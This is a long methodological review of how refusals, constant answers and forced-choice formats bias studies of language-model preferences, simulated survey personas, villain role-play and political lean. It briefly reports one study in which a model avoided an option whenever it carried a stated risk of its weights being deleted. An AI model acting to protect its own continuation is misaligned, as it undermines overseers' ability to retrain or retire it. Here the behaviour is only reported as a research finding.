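The last column overlaps with the others.

Hermes rarely refused. Most of its lost data came from malformed replies, and about a third of its replies hit the length limit. Hung had left extended reasoning on for every model, partly because Gemini rejects calls without it and partly because of a trial with seven calls per setting, in which four of Hermes's replies were cut off with reasoning off and none with it on. The trial was evidently too small to predict how often replies would be cut off over 1,425 calls.

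Claude refused far more often in the exchange-rate format than in the others. Across all eight models, that format produced 71.9% valid answers and 8.6% refusals, while the verbal ramp produced 92.3% valid answers. Hung's totals imply about 206 refusals in the exchange-rate format, and about 27 by the seven other models in the entire study. Claude must therefore have refused roughly 60% to 69% of its 300 exchange-rate calls, compared with 5% to 7% of its calls in the other four formats.

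Format alone can't explain the refusals, since GPT, Gemini and GLM refused nothing in any format. Hung concludes that refusal depends on the combination of model and format, and these figures support that. Claude's overall refusal rate of 18.4% depends on the mix of formats, and would have been much lower if Hung had left out exchange rates.

### What Claude's zeros might mean

When Claude gave a usable exchange-rate answer, it was always exactly zero. The zero could be a refusal expressed as a number, a sign of indifference, or a considered answer.

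The meaning of the zero is also unclear. Hung scores this format as a logarithm, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a score of zero would mean that the model valued the two outcomes equally. But Hung writes that Claude "answered exactly zero", which suggests that Claude wrote the number 0. Zero has no logarithm, and Hung doesn't explain how that answer became a score.

Claude seems unlikely to be generally indifferent, because its ranking of the 15 outcomes, averaged across formats, correlates at 0.50 to 0.54 with the rankings from GPT, Gemini, GLM and Kimi. A model with no preferences would produce noise, which shouldn't correlate with anything.

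Constant answers can still indicate indifference between a particular pair of options. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o always picked option A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They therefore treat constant answers as a 50–50 preference, which also made their fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But GPT-4o stopped always picking A when the sum changed, whereas Claude answered zero for every outcome it was asked to value.

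A model might answer zero after consideration, because it holds that free time or memory has no price for it. But Claude's zeros seem more likely to be disguised refusals, because it declined most questions of this kind outright and the zeros come from the minority it answered. The evidence that Gemini's zeros are refusals is weaker. It also answered zero 96% of the time on exchange rates, but it never refused in words.

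A researcher could test these readings by asking each question in both directions. If two hours of free time make up for one hour of repetitive work, then half an hour of repetitive work should balance one hour of free time. A rate of zero can't be reversed this way. Offering an explicit option to decline would help too. Hung saved every raw reply, so someone could also check what Claude wrote around its zeros.

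### From eight models to five

Before the main study, Hung sent each model 50 probes to screen for refusals. A model that engaged with at least half of them could take part, and one that engaged with fewer than a fifth could not. All eight models passed. Claude later refused at a rate equivalent to about nine in 50 probes, well within the limit.

The limit was much too loose for the planned analysis, however, which needed a score in every cell of a grid. The grid had 3,000 cells, one for each combination of 8 models, 15 outcomes, 5 formats and 5 repeats. Hung could not score 158 of them, or 5.3%. Hermes was missing 30.4% of its 375 cells and Claude 10.4%, so only about five of the missing cells were Llama's. The other five models had none missing.

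Hung kept every format and outcome and dropped every model with a gap. This complete-case analysis used 1,875 cells, or 62.5% of the grid. Along with 158 gaps, Hung discarded about 960 usable scores, including roughly 370 from Llama. Dropping Llama and Hermes also removed the comparison between them. They share a base model and differ only in post-training, and Hung had included them to see whether the base model or post-training shapes preferences.

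A better screen would require a minimum share of usable answers in each format, since a model's overall refusal rate can be low even if it declines most questions in one format. This would not solve the problem of selection, because a stricter screen might have excluded Claude before the study instead of after it. The researcher would still need to report which models failed and why.

The gaps are concentrated in three models, which shows that the answers are not missing *completely* at random. Hung argues from this that they are not missing at random, but the concentration doesn't show that, because the model and the format are both recorded.

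### What the 87.6% covers

Hung's main finding is that 87.6% of the model-specific preference signal changes with the format. Hung calculated this figure by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. One source, which Hung calls the model-by-outcome component, is differences between models that hold in every format, such as one model always ranking free time higher than other models do. Another, the three-way component, is differences that depend on the model, the format and the outcome together, such as that model ranking free time unusually high in forced choices but not on a ramp.

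format-dependent share = three-way component ÷ (three-way + model-by-outcome)

With Hung's estimates, this is 0.1963 ÷ (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876. The denominator covers only about a fifth of all the variation in scores. Much of the rest is variation between repeats or shifts that a format causes in every model alike.

Limited data would produce some apparent format dependence even if the format had no effect. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences. In these simulations, the share averaged 27.8% and never went above 44.2%, so the measured figure is far too high to come from limited data alone. The correlations between formats also suggest that format matters. Forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice had a correlation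 of only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one.

Gemini stayed in the study because it had no missing cells, although only about a dozen of its 300 exchange-rate answers were nonzero. Hung rescaled each model's scores within each format to the same spread, which would magnify those few answers. The result doesn't depend on this, since removing one format at a time left the share between 81% and 93%.

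Removing one model at a time also changed the share little, keeping it between 78% and 93%. But these checks cover only the five retained models and never add Claude, Llama or Hermes. The retained models were also more alike. Their average rankings correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.95, whereas Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.13 to 0.54 and Llama's at 0.42 to 0.60. If some of that difference is stable across formats, including Claude and Llama would increase the model-by-outcome component and lower the 87.6% share. If the difference comes from Claude and Llama reacting differently to particular formats, the share could rise instead.

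So the headline result applies only to GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. Hung applies the lesson to Anthropic's commitment to interview its models before retiring them, but the estimate excludes the only Anthropic model in the study. The warning is still sensible, because Claude's willingness to answer varied enormously by format and its preferences are probably not much steadier.

### Could the three models have stayed?

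Hung writes that a refusal is "evidence about the instrument and not a missing value", and follows this rule when reporting how each model responded. But the variance analysis can't use refusals, so it treats them as missing values and excludes the model's other answers too. Hung fixed the procedure in advance, names the dropped models and says that the estimates depend on dropping them. This guards against choosing a convenient subset after seeing the results, but the analysis still leaves out those models.

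Hung could easily have kept Llama. Averaging the five repeats would have filled every gap where at least one repeat had a score, though it would have left less information for separating the effect of the format from ordinary variation between repeats. Even if all the repeats were missing for some question, removing at most about five of the 15 outcomes would have completed Llama's grid, but the study would then have covered a narrower set of outcomes.

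A mixed-effects model is a statistical model that can be fitted to an incomplete grid, so it could use all the available scores. It assumes that the missing scores are missing at random, which may be reasonable for Hermes's truncated replies but is hard to defend for Claude's refusals. It also couldn't rescale Claude's exchange rates to the usual spread, because they are all zero and so have no spread.

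Hung could instead have dropped the exchange-rate format to keep Claude in the study. But this would have removed the questions Claude most objected to, so Claude would have looked more cooperative than it was. It also might not have been enough to keep Claude. Claude gave 523 unusable replies, and only 300 of its calls were about exchange rates, so at least 223 of those replies must have come from the other formats.

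Worst-case bounds would keep every model, but an exchange rate has no upper limit, so a missing answer could take any value. Hung suggests asking a version of the question with a bounded answer and raising the length limit for Hermes. These changes might bring back all eight models, although the bounded question is a new format that could get different answers.

The most direct way to apply Hung's own rule would be to analyse willingness to answer. Each of the 11,400 calls either produced a usable answer or didn't, so the data would be complete, and the same method could show how much participation depends on the model, the format and the outcome. This analysis would include Claude, although it wouldn't show what Claude prefers.

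### Refusals in other preference studies

Mazeika and colleagues told models to reply with only "A" or "B", and they report neither a refusal rate nor a rule for handling refusals. Their main analysis of how models value delayed rewards did exclude any model whose choices didn't form a consistent pattern. Their finding that larger models discount the future in a more humanlike way therefore applies to models that were consistent enough to measure.

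Mikaelson and colleagues counted only the answers 1, 2 and 3, with no category for refusals. They tested 48 combinations of a model and a consequence, and classed 26 as showing no trade-off. In 14 of those 26, the model's choices never varied. Five combinations met their standard for coherent preferences, which is 10% of all 48 but 15% of the 34 in which the model's choices varied.

These constant answers may not be refusals, because the prompt told the model to maximize its points and always picking 3 was one way to follow that instruction. Claude Opus 4.1 gave constant answers in four of its six categories, but it was evidently reading the conditions, because when picking 3 came with a stated risk that its weights would be deleted, it picked 3 only if that risk was zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave constant answers in all six categories, so there is no similar evidence that it was reading the conditions.

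Other researchers do state a rule for handling refusals. On a public values leaderboard that follows the method of Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety drops refusals and unreadable replies. If a model picks option A six times out of ten and refuses the other four times, its preference for A under this rule is 100%. Treating refusals as indifference, by counting each as half a vote for each option, would give 80%.

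Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when a good result would bring about an outcome they prefer, and found no reliable effect. In a separate test, after filtering out refusals, they found that work produced for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work produced for no stated cause. Refusing to write anything for a harmful cause is arguably a stronger reaction than writing badly, so this test may understate how strongly the models reacted.

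Dropping refusals is safe only if they are unrelated to the preferences under study. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 entities and then to advise a user on which of two should get a donation. In the first version of the experiments, the models refused so often that the accuracy data could not be interpreted, and the refusals appeared to be connected to the models' preferences. The researchers then started each reply with words of compliance, or told the model to do so, and repeated failed queries up to 100 times, which produced valid answers in at least 93% of cases.

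The researchers also ran the donation task without the compliant opening and counted the attempts needed to get a valid answer. All five models refused more often when they ranked the entities lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Leaving out refusals would therefore have removed mostly comparisons between disliked entities. One model failed to give a valid answer within 100 attempts in 37% of cases, and a robustness check left that model out.

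But a refusal doesn't always indicate dislike. Slama and colleagues also gave the models a reading test, in which a correct answer would supposedly win money for one of the entities. Two models that had refused donation questions never refused here. Another model had refused more often for entities it disliked when asked about donations, but in the reading test it refused more often for entities it preferred. Counting refusals as low preference scores would have been roughly right for that model in the first task and wrong in the second.

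Letting models decline to choose can also change the findings. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in specific dilemmas. When they let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral. After they excluded these answers, the rest matched the models' forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

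When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models, even after Mahajan and colleagues excluded those that answered neutrally more than 99% of the time. The answer format also affected whether more capable models seemed more consistent. Among the 16 models with capability scores, consistency rose with capability when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). There was no significant relationship when both kinds of question forced a choice or when both allowed neutral answers.

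## Simulated people whom some models will not play

In the studies covered so far, models mostly answered as themselves. Many other studies ask a model to answer as somebody else, such as a 34-year-old warehouse manager with two children, and use the reply as a stand-in for what that person would say. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), these synthetic respondents have spread quickly into commercial products because they answer within minutes, cost a fraction of what fieldwork costs and can represent groups that are hard to reach. Researchers also use them to test question wordings or guess the direction of an effect before recruiting anyone.

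*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) includes a simulated workplace survey in which switching models changed the responses more than rerunning the same one. Models rarely decline to answer on such bland subjects. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire as Lithuanian employees. Excluding technical failures, 99.2% of 22,291 calls produced a complete set of answers. Refusals become a problem when the topic is sensitive or the simulated person is someone the model has been trained not to imitate.

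### Accepting a role and staying in it

To play a person, a model has to accept the role, stay in it to the end, and express opinions or traits that its training may discourage. Partial adoption of a role is harder to spot than refusal because the model still produces an answer that a researcher can score. It may add a disclaimer, soften a harsh opinion, or slip back into answering as an AI. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a study of how well models keep to assigned roles, has a scoring guide for a model playing an undead king in a game. Treating the game world as real counts as full adherence, while a phrase like "as the AI antagonist" counts as a partial deviation. Complete immersion isn't always the right behavior, though, because the guide also requires the model to de-escalate at once if the player uses a safeword or shows real distress.

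A model that slips out of character can give the opposite answer. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) asked a model the same two-option questions while varying how much it was told about the Korean citizen it was meant to play. On a question about climate strategy, the model chose option A 97% of the time with a full persona, 19% when told only that it was a Korean citizen, and 1% with no persona. In the human survey, 70% of respondents chose A.

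If the model had dropped its persona in 28% of these interviews and then answered as it does without one, the overall share choosing A would have been 0.72 × 97% + 0.28 × 1%, or about 70%. The simulation would have matched the human survey only because of the interviews in which the model dropped its persona.

A model can also adopt a persona only partly without its wording showing this. In pilot runs, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that several models defaulted to the middle of the answer scale, so they told the models not to adjust their answers for social desirability. Even then, the answers of a typical simulated employee had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across the questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for a real one. A simple classifier could tell each model's answers from the human ones almost perfectly. An answer near the middle might mean that the model avoids strong opinions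 or that it predicts people badly, and researchers can't tell which from a response rate near 100%.

### Personas missing from a study of abortion stigma

Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, studied what chatbots assume about people who have had an abortion. They used a 20-item questionnaire that measures isolation, self-judgment, community condemnation and worries about being judged. In an earlier study, 627 American women had answered it. They wrote 627 personas with the same overall proportions of ages, races, education levels, religions and reproductive histories as the women, and six models answered as each persona three times.

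Only Llama-3.1-8B refused repeatedly. It declined 52, 64 and 55 questionnaires in the three runs, or 9% of the total. It refused 107 of the 627 personas at least once. These counts imply that it refused 60 personas in one run, 30 in two runs and 17 in all three.

The model gave different reasons for refusing. Some refusals cited the topic, stating that the model could not create content that "promotes or condones abortion". Others cited stigmatizing answer options in the questionnaire, or the fact that the persona was a minor. But neither the topic nor the persona was usually enough to cause a refusal. When the researchers asked only whether the persona had withheld information about her abortion from someone close to her, the model gave a valid answer in 1,877 of 1,881 attempts.

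The model refused personas from some groups much more often than others. The last column below shows what would have happened if the researchers had kept only the 520 personas that the model never refused.

| Group | Refused at least once | Share of all 627 personas | Share of the 520 never refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–18 | 60.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Less than high school | 61.2% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
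| Race or ethnicity "Other" | 75.0% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Very religious | 42.6% | 19.5% | 13.5% |
| Some college | 4.2% | 52.6% | 60.8% |

Sharma and colleagues averaged the valid runs for the 90 personas that had some, and dropped only the 17 that had none. This was better than a strict complete-case analysis, which would have more than halved the share of teenagers and of women who had not finished high school. The valid runs are a sensible substitute for the missing ones, since they come from the same model playing the same person.

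Dropping 17 personas can still distort a small group. If all 17 had been teenagers, teenagers' share of the sample would have fallen from 5.6% to 3.0%. The published breakdown covers the 107 personas refused at least once, so it doesn't show who the 17 were. A clue comes from a separate pair of questions about keeping the abortion secret from family and friends, on which the model refused 13 personas in every run. A statistical test on the women without a high-school education used 42 of the 49, so seven of the 13 came from a group that makes up less than 8% of all personas.

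The missing personas do not change the main result for Llama-3.1-8B. Worries about judgment were the highest of its four scores, at 56% of the maximum, but the lowest among the real women, at 29%. Giving all 17 missing personas the lowest or highest possible score would change the 56% only to about 54% or 57%, and would raise the next-highest score, isolation, from 42% to at most 44%.

Results for particular groups are less certain. The model gave women without a high-school education isolation scores about one point higher than it gave women with some college, on a scale that ends at 3.5. This gap was part of the study's steepest education gradient, and it involves a group the model often refused to play. The refusals probably didn't create the gap, though, because it grew to 1.6 points when the researchers repeated the comparison with closely matched personas and a more neutral prompt.

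Sharma and colleagues conclude that the safety filters most affected personas with signs of social vulnerability, those who were young, less educated, more religious or non-White. The figures only partly support this. The model also refused to play 34% of the women over 40. It refused women with degrees more often than women with some college (17% versus 4%), and the non-religious more often than the somewhat religious (24% versus 8%). For age, race, education and religiosity, the largest group had the lowest refusal rate, so the model may have been reacting to unusual profiles as much as to vulnerable ones. The traits also overlap, because the rules for building personas allowed at most seven of the 35 teenagers to have any college education.

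The researchers rightly report refusal as a separate result, but they compare 610 personas for this model with 627 for the others. They could easily have restricted every model to the same 610, which would have removed any doubt about the mismatch.

The researchers kept a model that sometimes refused but excluded Gemma-3-4B, which never did. Gemma's answers on community condemnation were almost the same whichever woman it was playing, so they revealed little about any of the 627 women. Its answers to the self-judgment items also failed a consistency check, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items on a scale rise and fall together. Gemma scored 0.52, and the researchers required 0.70. The exclusion was broader than it had to be, since Gemma's other two scales passed the check.

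The five remaining models did not necessarily play the women well. When asked how often the persona had withheld information about her abortion from someone close, none of them ever answered "never", while 36% of the women in the original study did.

### An earlier study with simulated therapy clients

Claude declined to be a therapy client as itself in 2025, but an earlier Claude model had played invented clients. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built client profiles from 300 transcripts of counseling sessions. One profile described an actor in his late twenties whose friends worried about his drug use. A model played the client in conversation with an AI therapist, then rated the session on several questionnaires. These ratings were used to evaluate the therapist, so a model that would not complete the questionnaires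 was of little use.

Claude 3 Haiku was one of the two best models at playing clients in conversation, but it occasionally refused to complete the questionnaires, so a model can evidently accept a role in one part of a study and decline it in another. Wang and colleagues write that the refusals were unrelated to the items or the client's profile, but they give no refusal counts to support this. If they are right, Haiku's missing answers were close to missing completely at random, unlike those of Llama-3.1-8B.

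Another model in the study, Mixtral 8×7B, sometimes gave ratings beyond the end of the scale, which could be a more damaging problem. Its explanations indicated that it did this when it judged that an item deserved an extreme rating. Discarding these ratings as invalid would remove the strongest opinions and pull the average toward the middle. For the final evaluation, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, which completed the forms more reliably.

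### Villains

Playing fictional characters can show whether models will express traits that their training discourages. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 model versions play 800 characters from novels and other stories, with 200 at each of four moral levels. An AI rater scored the severity of each inconsistency with a character's personality from 1 to 5. Average role-play scores fell as the characters became less moral.

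| Characters | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Yi and colleagues blame the models' lower scores for villains on safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. Scores dropped most where characters became selfish, and the villain traits with the heaviest penalties included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a family known for its safety training, had the highest score for flawed-but-good characters. Its score fell by 0.81 for villains, against an average fall of 0.52.

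Other results fit this explanation less well. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 played villains worse than any Claude model did, and Grok 4 did about as badly as Claude. Loyalty drew a heavier penalty than cruelty, even among villains (3.74 and 3.33), though there is no obvious reason for safety training to suppress loyalty. The study ranks models' safety training by reputation and does not measure it.

One example also makes simple reluctance look unlikely. In a scene between two scheming immortals, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the subtle manipulation with shouting, shoving and threats of physical harm. A model that was unwilling to portray bad people would be unlikely to add violence. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalize deceptive language more than aggression. It's also possible that good manipulation is just hard to write.

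The scores can't settle this, partly because they don't separate bad acting from declining to act. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, which probably reduced refusals, but they did not report how many remained. Their formula could also treat a refusal quite generously:

score = 5 − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction + 0.15 × turns of dialogue

If the rater recorded a one-line refusal as a single inconsistency of the highest severity, it would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 2.15, not far below the average villain's score. One of Claude's two immortals had deductions of 5 and 3, which leaves 0.5 before the bonus for dialogue, so she would need 11 turns to match the refusal's score. A rater might deduct more for a refusal, but counting refusals separately would have avoided the question of how much to deduct.

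Better evidence would come from making the same model more willing to play villains and checking whether its performances improve. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) comes close to this test. Its method for improving role-play made portrayals of immoral characters more faithful, which the paper warns malicious users could exploit. The improvement suggests that at least some of the shortfall is not a fixed limit on ability, although it doesn't show that the models had been unwilling. For now, a low score for playing villains is best read as a measure of how the model performs under that prompt, which doesn't separate inability from unwillingness.

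### Political role-play

Role-play can also draw out opinions that a model avoids giving when asked directly. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through 20 political scenarios, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one, the city installs cameras that use AI to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue, the character gets a warning for a minor infraction, and the police wrongly flag and interrogate the character. At each stage, the model describes its thoughts and decides what to do. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models directly for their views.

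Three AI judges scored each answer for commitment, from 0 for a refusal or no stance to 5 for a strong stance with a promise to act. The average score rose from 3.08 for direct questions to 4.47 in the role-play. The judges also rated how strongly the answers expressed ten political values, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition. The average number of strongly expressed values rose from 4.42 to 4.90.

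The commitment score combines how often a model takes a stance with how strong the stance is. An average of 3.08 could come from a model that always takes a moderate position, or from one that takes a firm position, scored at 4.4, on 70% of questions and refuses the rest. Some of the rise could therefore come from models answering questions they used to refuse, rather than taking stronger stances. Some of it comes from the prompts, since a model asked what is "non-negotiable" can hardly reply without taking a position.

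The role-play had much less effect on the direction of the answers. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the models moved by an average of 0.61 points between the first stage and the last, and none moved by more than 8.5. This suggests that the pressure made the answers firmer but did not change which side they took, at least after a scenario had begun.

It's less clear whose values these are. The scenarios describe a situation but give the model very little personality, so it has to supply the rest. Qwen invented personal details, and Grok and GPT sometimes adopted religious personalities. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate a model's own tendencies from those of the character it is playing. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. In its debrief on the camera scenario, Grok wrote that it had stayed in character as a privacy absolutist, but also that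 its stance "wasn't performative".

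## Political tests that score a refusal as a position

Scoring a political questionnaire requires a number for every reply, and a model that only sets out both sides has not supplied one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and gave only the left-leaning side in the other 7%. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers.

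The Post put both-sides answers in their own category. Scoring them at the middle of a left–right scale would make Gemini look like a centrist, while dropping them as refusals would leave only left-leaning answers and might make Gemini look like a committed partisan.

### Scoring refusals at the midpoint

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, reports results with and without midpoint scoring. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, a scripted user usually revealed a randomly assigned political view, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). To test whether the systems tell users what they want to hear, Timoneda used a slope as the main measure: the average rise in the score for each step along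 a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal users.

Timoneda counts any reply in which the system gives no view of its own as a refusal, including a balanced summary of the debate. The main analysis leaves refusals out, because declining to judge between two sides is different from holding a moderate view. An appendix scores them all as 5, the midpoint. The argument is that a person who reads a both-sides answer comes away with a midpoint position, and that developers evaluate such answers this way.

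| System | Abortion answers refused | Slope without refusals | Slope with refusals scored as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none | none |

Without refusals, DeepSeek follows its users about twice as closely as GPT does. With refusals scored as 5, it follows them about half as closely. The arithmetic is simple:

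average with refusals = 5 + response rate × (average of the answers − 5)

DeepSeek took a position in 16% of its answers to strongly conservative users, and those answers averaged about 0.1, almost a total ban. Scoring the other 84% at the midpoint of 5 gives an overall average of 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.84 × 5, or about 4.2, which is within the 4 to 6 range that Timoneda had defined in advance as neutral.

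On climate change, the same rule of scoring refusals as 5 has the opposite effect. A 10 on that scale is the scientific consensus, and nearly all the answers are close to it, so a 5 is a big departure. Gemma's refusals went to climate skeptics, so scoring them as 5 raises its slope from 0.20 to 0.69 and makes Gemma look as if it had told skeptics that the science was doubtful. Declining to state the consensus to a skeptic is arguably a mild way of humoring them, but it is different from agreeing.

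Scoring refusals as a position can also change what a slope measures while barely changing its value. On Catalan independence, Grok's slope is 0.46 without refusals and 0.47 with them. Grok took a position in 56% of its answers to strongly unionist users and 5% of its answers to strongly pro-independence users. On a scale where 0 is strongly unionist, those positions averaged 1.38 and 2.07, a difference of only 0.7 points. With refusals scored as 5, the averages become about 3.0 and 4.9, and most of that gap comes from Grok refusing the pro-independence users much more often.

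Midpoint scoring makes most sense when a researcher wants to know how far the text users receive leans on average. Even then, it fits a balanced summary much better than a refusal to discuss the subject, which gives the reader no position.

Scoring a refusal as a position can also inflate a model's agreement with political parties. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares models with Swiss politicians on a questionnaire with four possible answers, worth 0, 25, 75 and 100. Unreadable answers get 50, which no politician could have chosen. The agreement score penalizes the squared distance between a model's answer and a party's, and an answer of 50 is never more than 50 points from any party's. A model that refused every question would therefore score at least 75 out of 100 for agreement with every party, left or right.

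The study limits this problem by analyzing only the 66 of 72 models that met its criteria for refusals and completeness. Its main questionnaire result, that these models cluster on the center-left, held for every replacement value tested.

### Forcing an answer

A forced-choice prompt requires the model to pick one of the listed answers and includes no option to decline. If this works, every model answers every item, so the researcher has no missing answers to fill in. Forced choice also resembles some real uses, such as an app that uses a model to label or rank policy proposals.

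Stricter instructions can reduce refusals. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six open models 414 questions from American opinion polls. The loosest instruction asked for one of the listed options, while stricter ones asked for a single letter or for a reply that began with a letter. Five models refused most often under the loosest instruction. The exception, Llama 2 7B, had the highest refusal rate, at 51.4%.

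Researchers at the time often used a more forceful method that ignored the model's written reply. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first token. The researcher compares the probabilities of the option letters and records the most likely one as the answer. Wang and colleagues found that this letter differed from the written answer up to 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable share had other causes. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, although the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

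These models are old, and commercial developers rarely give researchers the probabilities that this method needs, but the effect of wording is still relevant. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judged how offensive a text was. When the prompt did not require an answer, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40%. The wording made little difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Forcing an answer therefore seems to matter most on sensitive material, which includes much of politics.

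Timoneda's follow-up messages are a milder form of forcing, because the user asks for a direct answer without requiring a particular format. This table shows how often three systems took a position on Catalan independence.

| System | First question | First follow-up | Second follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19% | 95% | 97% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9% | 32% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1% | 13% | 61% |

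All three systems would seem reticent in a study that asked only one question, but DeepSeek would seem forthcoming after one follow-up. Later answers may also differ in content from earlier ones. Grok's answers to strongly unionist users averaged 2.80 at the first question and 1.23 at the second follow-up, although the first average comes from only five answers.

Attempts to force an answer can also fail outright. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

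The best evidence that successfully forcing models to answer doesn't distort the result comes from *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which tested models for social bias with and without an option to skip. Models used the option, especially when they had to compare two groups, but having it rarely changed the measured bias by more than 5 percentage points. The answers they still gave were divided in much the same way as the forced ones. A model's skip rate was also a poor guide to its bias, so a high skip rate is not evidence of fairness.

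That test was about social bias, and its result does not hold for every subject. Neutral options changed the results a great deal in the value dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues used. The safest course is to run a test both with and without neutral options.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a stronger objection to studies that find a left-wing lean. Most of them use forced choices, which rule out balanced answers, so the lean could be a product of the format. The model it tested gave balanced answers to all 84 of the study's open-ended political prompts. This is a good reason not to assume that users hear left-wing opinions in ordinary conversation. But if a model consistently picks the left-wing option when it has to choose, that is still a fact about the model, and it matters to anyone who builds a product that requires a choice.

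### Removing a question for every model

A researcher can compare models only on the questions that all of them answered, instead of forcing answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* does this with the European Social Survey. Ten models received each of 53 questions 20 times, and the main analysis drops the eight questions that at least one model always refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered seven of those eight.

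The study scores how closely each model's answers match those of the survey's respondents. For one person and one question, the score is 1 minus the distance between the two answers divided by the number of options. The table shows averages for five of the models.

| Model | Questions answered | Score on all questions it answered | Score on the shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
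| Mistral Large | 53 | 0.717 | 0.708 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 0.607 | 0.581 |

Removing the eight questions barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused most of them, but it lowered the scores of several models that had answered. DeepSeek V4's two averages imply a score of about 0.77 on the removed questions, compared with 0.61 on the rest. The removed questions were mostly about controversial topics or specific institutions, and DeepSeek's answers to them were closer to the public's than usual. Removing them therefore widened Claude Opus 4.7's lead over DeepSeek from 0.114 to 0.137. The order of the top six models stayed the same.

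The shared questions don't fully remove the effect of reticence either. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two highest scorers, both tend to choose the middle of the scale. On a five-point question, a middle answer is at most two points from anyone else's, so it scores at least 0.6, while an answer at either end can score as low as 0.2. Some of their apparent agreement with Europeans may therefore come from avoiding strong answers.

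Removing contentious questions can also change a study's findings about people. The models agreed less with religious respondents than with secular ones. The researchers suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain some of this difference, since most models either refuse them or answer in favor of equal rights. If a refusal removes such a question, the difference could shrink for all ten models, including those that answered.

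The choice of questions also affected other results in the study. On the shared questions, a respondent's country explained at least as much of the variation in agreement as 15 social and demographic traits combined. But on a subset of 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium.

Comparing models only on the items they all answered prevents any model from gaining or losing because it answered an easier set. However, the comparison then covers only items that the model with the most refusals answered, and adding another model that often refuses could shrink it further.

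### Leaving out only the refused replies

*GYROval* keeps all 20 models and leaves out only their refusals. Each item describes a situation and two defensible courses of action, one closer to religious authority or obedience and the other closer to secular values or personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side.

With a score of this kind, refusing 2% of the time could shift a model's result by at most 2 percentage points, while refusing 40% of the time could shift it by up to 40.

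*GYROval*'s main finding is that the models keep roughly the same order across topics, roles, languages and sampling settings, even where their scores shift by more than 20% of the scale. Refusals affect this order less than they affect the scores. A few missing answers would change it only if they moved one model past another, which is most likely when two models have nearly equal scores.

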